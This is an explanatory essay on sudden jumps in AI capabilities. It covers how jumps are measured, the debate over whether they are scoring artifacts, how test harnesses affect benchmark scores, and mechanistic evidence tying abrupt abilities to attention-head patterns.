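# Sudden jumps in AI capabilities: how to explain them and when to stop explaining

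## What counts as a capability jump, and what would explain it

A capability jump is a gain in measured AI ability much larger than the earlier pattern predicted. One much-cited example is arithmetic in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020 and built in several sizes. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the small versions scored close to zero, even as the computation used to train them rose through several powers of ten. The score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists this case with dozens of similar ones. Researchers have since argued about whether anything sudden happened inside these models and, if so, what would explain it.

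### How a model gets its abilities

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, start out random. In each of many small training steps, an algorithm runs the model on some text and adjusts the parameters to make the correct next word slightly more probable. Nobody programs in the rules of arithmetic, such as carrying the one, and Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) notes that GPT-3 could multiply two-digit numbers without being explicitly trained to. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says more generally that developers choose the learning algorithm and find out afterwards what the finished model can do.

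Model size usually means the number of parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOPs. The two have mostly risen together, so plotting results against either one gives a similar graph. As both rise, the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve that researchers can extend to predict a larger model's loss before training it.

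A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores on individual tasks often improve abruptly with scale, which is puzzling because overall loss falls smoothly and predictably. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) credits this observation to Ganguli and colleagues.

### Size, training steps and the calendar

The jump appears on a plot of arithmetic performance against model size. Each point is a separately trained model, and the puzzle is what the larger model has that the smaller one lacks.

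A researcher can also save copies of one model as it trains and test each copy. If the score stays flat for thousands of steps and then climbs within a few hundred, that is a jump during training. The number of parameters stays fixed throughout, so a change in size can't have triggered the jump, and the cause must lie in the learning process.

Plots of capability over calendar time combine the effects of several causes. The points are usually the best models that rival companies had released by each date, and a jump may come from a new training method, a much bigger budget, or a release that a company held back for a while. Even when capability improves smoothly with model size, a company that skips a size can produce a jump in the calendar plot. An ability can also appear abruptly at a certain size but barely show in the calendar plot, because the headline measures average over many tasks.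 An explanation of one of these plots may therefore be useless for another, and a good deal of confusion comes from people quoting a result about model size in an argument about this year's progress.

The best-known definition applies to plots of performance against model size. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. CSET observes that neither suddenness nor unpredictability is part of the definition itself, though Wei and colleagues plainly intended both, since the scores in their plots stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above it.

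The definition dates from a time when language models seemed to differ mainly in size. Even so, Wei and colleagues warned against treating the size at which an ability appears as a property of the ability itself. Arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA, a Google model. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance at 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion scored near chance.

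### Measuring a jump in years

The history of technology provides terms for describing jumps over calendar time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which covers about twenty areas from ships to superconductors, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from extrapolation. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates this by dividing the gain by the earlier yearly rate of progress and subtracting the years that actually passed.

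Suppose a benchmark score stands at 40 and has been rising by 5 points a year. Half a year later, a new model scores 60. That 20-point gain would have taken four years at the old rate. It took half a year, so the size of the jump is three and a half years. If the score had stayed at 40 for four years and then risen to 60, the size would be zero, even if the release looked dramatic.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, large if it equals at least a hundred, and robust if the new point clearly breaks with a well-formed trend. Such discontinuities are rare in the history of technology, and jumps in AI look tiny by comparison. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to company figures quoted by a commenter on the essay *Over Eight Months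 of Progress in Two*, the model scored about 5.8 points above trend on Anthropic's capability index. The trend was 13.6 points a year, so the model was a little over five months ahead. That would be a small jump for bridge spans, but it is a large one in AI, where the record can change hands every few weeks, so measuring jumps in years of progress suits AI better than the ten- and hundred-year thresholds do.

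Identifying a jump requires a baseline. The invented score of 60 is a jump only if we expected 42.5, and that expectation depends on which curve we think past scores were following. The choice of curve can change the result a great deal, as it does for the Royal Navy's largest warships. If one extends their past growth as a straight line or an exponential, tonnage made eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years from 1637 to 1876, and displacement made six. If one uses a hyperbolic curve, which steepens towards the vertical, neither measure made a jump of more than ten years. The same change of curve takes the *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, from about 400 years ahead of its time to 11 or 13.

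AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow another pattern, and does not search for better-fitting curves. That seems sensible, since a flexible enough choice of curve can make almost any jump look like part of the trend. But this is a convention, and someone who uses a different one can conclude from the same data that there is no jump to explain.

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress fails when the baseline is zero. Any rise from zero counts as infinitely many years of progress, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) treats such cases separately. GPT-3's arithmetic comes close to being one of them. Its score had hardly moved before the jump, so there is no usable earlier rate to divide by, and the scores are plotted against model size rather than time. Measuring jumps in years suits broad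 measures that were already improving.

### Step changes, slope changes and the two indices

If the invented score of 60 rises to 65 a year later and 70 the year after, progress has returned to its old rate from a higher level, and the jump was a step change. If it rises to 75 and then 90, the rate has tripled, which is a slope change on top of the step. Nobody can tell on the day of the jump which it will be. AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to leave the expected rate of progress roughly unchanged after one surprising point, and to assume a new trend only after a second surprise in a row.

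A technology can jump ahead of its trend and start improving faster at around the same time. The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, discovered in 1987, put the record temperature for superconductivity 140 years ahead of trend, and around the same time the yearly improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden change in either the level or the rate as discontinuous. It distinguishes both from very fast progress along one steep curve, which can feel just as abrupt to people living through it.

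Single benchmarks are poor instruments for telling these apart over several years, because early models all score near zero and late ones all near the top. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes it, a statistical model estimates a capability C for every AI model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for every benchmark, so that together they fit the scores people have observed:

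expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point, so the same progress can look quite different on two benchmarks. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML rises from 39% to 59%, while its expected score on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult, rises from 25% to 72%. The ECI scale is a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. The placements are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, a score of 161.7 with a 90% interval almost six points wide, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace.

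Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the relevant part of the Mythos Preview documentation, the AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines these with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the two sets, so AECI figures can't be compared directly with public ECI figures. To look for slope changes, Anthropic fits one straight line up to a chosen model and another from there on, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up.

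Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how much such a finding depends on the baseline. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of the four, two straight lines predicted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast, so the fit includes both a step and a change of slope. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and older models 6. For any single measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, and those curves have no jump in 2024.

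Even the estimated date of an acceleration depends on the method used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

### What the question "why?" is asking

Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of cases and found few compelling explanations for any of them. An explanation of a jump should at least name something without which the jump would not have happened, or would have happened somewhere else. People often also want a way to predict where the next jump will come, but somebody may learn what caused one jump long after the fact and still be unable to predict the next.

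The explanation also depends on which why-question we ask. A contrast question asks why one thing happened rather than a specific alternative. GPT-3's arithmetic raises several contrast questions.

Presumably, the ability appeared at all because the training text contains sums, and a model that gets them right predicts the text better.

Training on sums doesn't explain why the jump happens at this size rather than a tenth of it, since the small models were trained on sums too. Wei and colleagues offer some conjectures about tasks in general. A problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers, and a task that depends on knowledge may need enough parameters to store it.

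Model size can't explain why the jump came at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA, because the difference in threshold size is what needs explaining. Possible explanations include differences in the training data, the architecture, and how each model breaks numbers into digits.

We can also ask why the jump happened in this run rather than in another run of the same model on the same data. The two runs are set up to differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices of training, such as the starting parameters and often the order of the data. If only one run acquires the ability, or one acquires it much later than the other, the seed is the only difference we can cite, and many people will feel that it doesn't explain much.

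A complete answer to one of these questions can leave the next unanswered. When two researchers disagree about whether a jump has an explanation, it is worth checking first whether they have the same contrast in mind.

### Unexplained facts and brute facts

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with accepted expectations and that people think needs an explanation. Like a jump, it is relative to a baseline. Many facts about language models have no explanation but don't bother anyone, because no one expected anything different.

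Some unexplained facts are explained later. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed building a different kind of model of about the same size. Two years later, PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested, so more scale was enough. This is a reason to be cautious about plausible explanations for a model's failures, since this one turned out to be unnecessary.

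Other facts very probably have an explanation that nobody will ever find. PaLM succeeded at 62 billion parameters where larger models failed, and the reason must lie at least partly in its data or its design. Finding out which would mean retraining the model many times, changing one thing at a time, and Wei and colleagues say the computation would cost too much.

A brute fact has no explanation. The usual candidates are the fundamental laws of physics and the existence of anything at all. Philosophers also have an older, stronger notion of emergence that is close to this, but the 2022 definition doesn't imply that emergent abilities are brute facts. A failed search for an explanation doesn't show whether a fact is brute or merely unexplained. For example, people could state the relation between the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas before they could explain it, and the kinetic theory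 later derived it from the motion of molecules.

There are five views about capability jumps. Several can be true of the same jump because they answer different questions of the form "why this rather than that?", but the last two contradict each other.

- The jump comes from the measurement: the underlying ability grew smoothly, and the way of scoring it turned smooth growth into a sudden rise, a metric artifact.
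- The jump is real and has a mechanism, some change in the model or its training that researchers can find.
- The ability may have an explanation, but its timing is chance, and another random seed would have brought it earlier, later or not at all.
- Some jumps are brute facts, and for those the search for an explanation has no object.
- Every fact has an explanation, a claim that philosophers call the principle of sufficient reason, and so no jump may be left unexplained, even if nobody ever finds out why it happened.

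## The view that the jump lies in the measurement

An arithmetic test can give credit only when the whole answer is right, or for each correct digit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this choice of scoring accounts for many of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported. On their account, models improve smoothly with size, and an all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden.

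Many of the reports came from BIG-bench, a set of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* recounts that scores on most of these tasks rose steadily with model size, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. The arithmetic test on which GPT-3's and LaMDA's scores jumped gave credit only for perfect answers. If the question was 100 plus 278, answers of 376 and −9.34 both scored zero.

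### The same answers, scored twice

Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted as correct, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the model's answer into the right one. A token is a piece of text that a model reads or writes as a unit, here roughly one digit. On this measure the models improved steadily with size. Because the answers were the same, the difference between the two curves came from the scoring alone.

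Schaeffer and colleagues next examined the small models' scores of zero. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred sums, so it looks as if it can't add at all. They generated many more problems and found that every model in the family did better than chance, even when only perfect answers counted. So the small models had some ability to add, but they succeeded too rarely for the original tests to detect it.

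They also predicted that each extra digit in the answer would make perfect answers rarer by about the same factor, and that edit distance would grow roughly in proportion to the answer's length. Both predictions held. This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper, because the predictions were specific and could easily have failed.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities on BIG-bench, over 92% appeared under two metrics: exact match and multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That figure would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use these two metrics, since most jumps will appear under the most widely used metrics whatever causes them. Their partial reply is that BIG-bench often scores a task in several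 ways, so jumps could have appeared under the other metrics too. They could also rescore LaMDA, because its outputs were available, and its jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth. They couldn't test PaLM, the source of some of the most surprising jumps, because it was private.

### How smooth progress produces a jump

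Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the tokens are independent, so that getting one right makes the next neither more nor less likely to be right. Then the chance of a perfect answer is

exact-match accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens:

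| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors from the average answer but leaves exact-match accuracy near zero. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more errors and increases exact-match accuracy by 32 points. One more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 points to the score around p = 0.5 and about 4 points around p = 0.9. The second improvement can therefore look dramatic, and the first negligible, without anything unusual happening inside the model.

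Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a one may well get several digits wrong together, and clustered errors like these weaken the effect. If the model always gets either every digit right or every digit wrong, exact-match accuracy is simply p, and the harsh scoring doesn't make the jump any sharper. The formula is a rough approximation, supported by the GPT-3 results, which had about the shape it implies.

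A jump can also appear when answers are short, as in multiple-choice tests. On a question with two options, a model goes from wrong to right when its probability for the correct one rises only from 0.49 to 0.51. The same happens whenever a test applies a pass mark to a quantity that grows smoothly. The rise tends to look sharper on a benchmark of very similar problems than on a varied one. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and the model's scores on the problems form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. As its average score climbs from 90 to 110, the share of problems it passes goes from 2% to 98%. If the standard deviation is 20, the same climb takes the share from 31% to 69%.

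Schaeffer and colleagues used both devices to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, and for some cutoffs the ability seemed to arrive abruptly. They got the same result with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only if a network classified several characters in a row correctly.

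This proves that scoring can produce a convincing jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges. Stanford HAI's press account, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), is less careful. In it, Schaeffer concludes that if human-level general AI arrives, people should be able to see it coming. That is a claim about forecasting, and a smooth curve drawn after the event isn't enough to support it.

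### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

Scores for the newest models depend not only on the marking scheme but also on the harness, the software around a model during a test. The harness passes the questions in and the answers out, and it determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. On the same day in September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

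The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward the notes it writes, but its private reasoning is lost between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed, which preserve private reasoning between requests and condense the older part of a long conversation to save space. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result under the Standard harness.

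OpenAI had already complained about the official set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old moves, the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the account is plausible, since a player who must work out the game afresh on each turn will learn slowly.

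OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the right comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. This reduces the jump from 92 points to 55. It shrinks further, to about 33 points, if the earlier model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%.

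The marking scheme is nonlinear too. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 would get 1%. But official runs stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is 4%, and improving from ten times to six times the human number doesn't change the score. The baseline also changed in April 2026, from the second-best human player to the median one. If the second-best player needed 10 actions on some level and the median player needed 14, a model that needed 20 would have gone from 25% to 49% without playing any better. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparisons across that date mix up the effects of the agent, the games and the scoring.

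Even so, I would not put most of Astra's gain down to the squaring, and neither does the evidence from the replays.

ARC Prize observed an almost binary pattern in frontier models, in which a model that has understood a game plays it about as efficiently as a person. Squaring does not change the score for a level played at human efficiency. ARC Prize itself calls Astra a step-function change in capability but declines to call it general intelligence.

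Harnesses can also supply abilities that a model lacks. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Before the launch, researchers had built harnesses around a few public games and then tried them on others. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In the first case, the people who wrote the harness presumably supplied much of the relevant insight. ARC Prize now publishes both official scores because it says the two harnesses test different things. It publishes only one run for each setting, so small differences between scores mean little.

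### Whether ability has equal units

A more radical version of the measurement view applies to every plot of AI progress. Calling a gain unusually large means comparing it with earlier gains, which requires units that stay the same size along the scale. Degrees Celsius meet this condition, but nobody has shown that any measure of general AI ability does.

Benchmark points clearly don't all represent the same amount of progress, since the amount depends on which problems the benchmark's designers happened to include. The invented jump from 40 to 60 had a size of three and a half years. If a point above 40 represents only half as much progress as a point below it, the gain is worth two years of earlier progress instead of four, and the jump shrinks to a year and a half.

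Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The ECI's formula assumes that every benchmark has the same type of S-shaped curve, and this assumption determines the distances between models. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, stretching part of the capability scale and adjusting the curves to match would fit the scores equally well. New benchmarks also arrive together with new models, as when researchers were writing many new mathematics and coding tests while the reasoning models of 2024 came out. If those tests separate strong models more finely than the old ones did, some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tests.

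Time seems to be a better unit, but using it doesn't settle which scale measures ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a software task must take a human before a model fails at it half the time. One edition of its figures gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If each minute were an equal amount of ability, this update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings.

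The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain away every jump. Stretching a scale keeps the models in the same order, and the stretch must apply to all of them. Suppose one company's models pass through a range of scores in ten small steps and another company's model crosses it in a single release. A stretch that shrinks the single leap also shrinks the ten steps, so the contrast remains. Another measure is the number of months rivals take to match a new model, which depends only on the models' order and release dates. Temperature measurement once had a similar problem, because thermometers with different liquids disagreed slightly between their fixed points. Thermodynamics eventually supplied a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid, but AI research has no comparable theory yet.

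### Objections to the smooth measure

Schaeffer and colleagues say that a researcher can create or remove a jump by choosing the metric. A smooth curve can therefore also result from the choice of metric, and anyone who wants one and has dozens of metrics to try can probably find it. Edit distance isn't obviously the fairer measure of arithmetic. If the correct answer is 378, it scores 376 and 978 the same because each has one wrong digit, although the first is off by 2 and the second by 600. A model can also earn partial credit without learning to add, by learning that sums of four-digit numbers usually have four or five digits.

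Jason Wei, who compiled a list of emergent abilities, has argued that for something like arithmetic only the right answer matters. A payroll program that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless. The jump in perfect answers is therefore real for users, and the formula p^L explains how smooth improvement in p produces it. "Metric artifact" is a good name for a jump only if we care about the smooth quantity rather than perfect answers.

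Even with a smooth metric, we may not be able to predict when an ability will become usable. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or at what point. The formula strengthens her objection, because a small error in p becomes a large error in the forecast of the usable ability. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.9 in the next model but could be wrong by 0.05 either way, the predicted chance of getting a ten-token answer right ranges from about 20% to 60%.

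Even if per-digit accuracy rises smoothly, the formula doesn't explain why it would rise so steeply. A model's loss on a correct token is −ln p, so between the first and last rows of the table the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.03, a factor of about 23. Average loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly as models grow. If per-digit accuracy in arithmetic really climbs this far over a modest range of sizes, then the models are getting better at arithmetic much faster than at text in general.

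Changing the metric does not remove every jump. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain in the literature even with continuous metrics and single-step answers. In 2026, researchers reported sharp jumps in the probability of the correct token itself, which an all-or-nothing score cannot explain.

### Predicting usable ability

If most jumps are artifacts of scoring, researchers should be able to use smooth measurements of small models to forecast a large model's downstream performance, meaning its performance on real tasks rather than its loss in predicting text. Recent attempts have had mixed success.

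The most encouraging result comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that accuracy on twelve benchmarks follows a simple law:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that the researchers fit separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. The law is closely related to the formula for perfect answers. If accuracy is p^L, then −log Q equals L times −log p, so if the loss per token falls as a power of compute, −log Q does too. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage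 points on average and by 5.6 in the worst case, a set of school mathematics problems.

However, they fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because results below that level were too noisy. The method therefore predicts how an ability will grow once it is visible. Someone who had only the small GPT-3 models, with arithmetic scores close to zero, would have had no usable results to fit.

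Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and asked whether performance was a simple function of loss, one that becomes a straight line after a standard transformation. It was for 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to read, or improved suddenly. Only the last of these is a jump, but the result means that a smooth fall in loss is a poor guide to performance on many tasks. The experimental set-up also mattered. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's experiments and followed a clean trend in another's.

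The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, predicted from compute rather than loss, and allowed an S-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues pooled more varied tasks and counted S-shaped curves as hard to extrapolate. Prediction seems to work for a developer who controls the recipe and already sees some success on the task. It works much less well for an outsider, or for an ability that no small model has yet shown. A newer paper, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), adds that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks, and that even a smoother, task-specific loss may fail to track the performance people care about.

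### What is left to explain when the jump disappears

On the measurement view, researchers should stop looking for the cause of a jump once the jump disappears under fair measures, because there was no sudden event to explain. A fair measure is one that a researcher could have defended before seeing the results, not one chosen only because it gives a smooth curve. A model also shouldn't be able to do well on it without making progress on the task itself.

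GPT-3's arithmetic comes close to meeting this standard. Perfect answers took off at 13 billion parameters, rather than at a tenth of that size, because accuracy per digit had been rising smoothly and had reached the range where p^L climbs steeply. We don't need to look for something that switched on inside the 13-billion-parameter model. We still need to explain why accuracy per digit rises with size and why it rises so fast.

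Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet the standard. Correcting for the harness makes the jump smaller, but under identical conditions Astra still scores 33 points above the best earlier score mentioned here, and changing the scoring formula would probably not remove that gain.

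## The view that a real jump has a mechanism that can be found

If a jump survives every fair change of metric, the next step is to look for what changed inside the model. This has worked best with small language models and very simple tasks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies when in training several abilities appeared and traces them to changes in a few parts of the network. When the researchers copied those changes into an earlier version of the same model, it could do tasks it had previously failed.

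### Attention heads

Those parts are attention heads. Most language models are transformers, networks in which the computation at each token can use information from earlier tokens. An attention head determines how much information comes from each one. For every token, the head computes weights over the tokens so far, which add up to 1 and are called its attention pattern. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes a lot of information, and one with a weight of 0.01 contributes almost none. Early in training the weights are nearly equal, but many useful patterns are sparse, with almost all the weight on a few tokens.

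The best-known example is the induction head. When a text contains "atten" followed by "tion" and "atten" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token that followed "atten" the first time, which makes "tion" the likely continuation. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that passes each token information about the one before it. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, early in training. They argued that these heads are mainly responsible for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

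### When an ability appears

Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training, called checkpoints. They studied models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten training runs per size, each using a different random seed. Each run has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, plus a few from the first 512 steps.

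Each test is a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt contains a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without the 9. In other tests, the model must complete a word that has occurred before or number the next item in a list. The hardest test, called indirect object identification, is an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands someone a drink. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once.

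A model has the ability if the right token is its most probable next token at the final checkpoint. The point of emergence is the first training step t at which

argmax p_t(y | x) = y*

Here x is the prompt, y* is the right token, and p_t(y | x) is the probability the model gives to token y at step t. To save time, Baherwani and colleagues searched by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints. This works only if the model doesn't lose the right answer after finding it, and they checked that it doesn't.

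All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string. At smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size, which differed only in the seed, learned it at quite different times.

"Most probable token" is an all-or-nothing criterion, so Schaeffer and colleagues would expect it to produce jumps. Baherwani and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the right token. It stayed very low until the point of emergence, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This is good evidence against a metric artifact, though not conclusive. Neighbouring checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, about 0.7% of the run, and closer ones might show a steep but continuous climb. Plotting probability can also make a rise look more sudden. The model computes a raw score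 for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a steadily rising score produces an S-shaped probability curve. The stronger evidence for a mechanism comes from the researchers' interventions.

### Patching the later pattern into the earlier model

In activation patching, researchers replace part of one model's internal computation with the corresponding part from another run. Baherwani and colleagues used this technique on the first checkpoint that could do a task and the one just before it, which couldn't.

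1. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They ran the earlier model on the same prompt, but gave one of its heads the later model's pattern. A head's output is normally S × V, where S holds the attention weights and V the information available from each token. The patched head computed S′ × V, with S′ from the later model and V from the earlier one. The rest of the earlier model stayed as it was.
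3. They noted how much this raised the probability of the right token, restored the head, and repeated the procedure for every other head.
4. They patched the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

With these patches, the earlier model produced the right answer. Baherwani and colleagues plot the recovery as curves but give no percentage. They say in one passage that the patches recovered most of the ability and in another that they closed the whole gap between the two checkpoints. Patching fewer heads recovered less, because the heads have complementary functions. For example, copying the string takes both a head that attends to the previous token and one that copies.

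This is stronger evidence than the patterns and the ability appearing together. Much changes in a network over a thousand training steps, and the patterns might have sharpened as a by-product of another change that caused the ability. In that case, forcing them on the earlier model would have had no effect. In-context learning shows how timing can mislead. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note that later work credited a different set of heads with learning from worked examples in a prompt.

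The earlier model could use the patched-in patterns at once, so it must already have had the machinery that turns them into an answer. Timing alone can't distinguish this from a case in which everything had to change together. An intervention that produces the ability on demand is therefore also a promising test of when to stop looking for a mechanism.

This explanation has some weaknesses. In copying tasks, the attention pattern largely reveals the answer, because once a head attends to the 9, the model only has to copy it. This fits the claim that finding the right token was the hard part, but it doesn't explain how the later model learned to find it.

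Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to show the recovery. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads, so some may help on one prompt by luck. When the researchers compared the heads chosen on different copying prompts, the overlap averaged 23%, against about 5% for randomly chosen heads. In one run the overlap was only 7%. Some of the same heads evidently contribute each time, but the set varies considerably between prompts.

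Many of the most effective heads were turning into attention sinks, which put their weight on the first token whatever the text. Baherwani and colleagues discarded these before choosing the 16, to focus on patterns they could interpret, so their explanation may leave out part of what raised the probability of the right answer.

### A task with a known pattern

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task in which they did know it. The model sees 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. A hidden matrix A, which stays fixed throughout training, determines the answer:

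f(x) = Ax mod 2

Each row of A picks out three of the original bits, and the corresponding output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. To predict it, the model has to find the three positions and work out whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s.

A transformer with one layer and eight heads learned this in steps. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. When the researchers split the loss by output bit, they found that each drop came from the model learning one row of A. In one drop they examined closely, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads moved together from nearly equal weights towards the right positions for a single row. With another seed, the model learned the rows in a different order and at different times.

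They then supplied the pattern by adding a bonus to the attention scores at the positions given by A. The model now learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depends on eight of the 16 bits, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one given the pattern finished in under 1,000. The odd-or-even calculation was evidently easier to learn than the pattern.

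The steps in the loss come from the task. A model that has found only two of the three relevant bits still can't predict the output better than chance, so finding some of the bits doesn't lower the loss. Harsh scoring can't explain the steps, because loss falls with any improvement in the probabilities.

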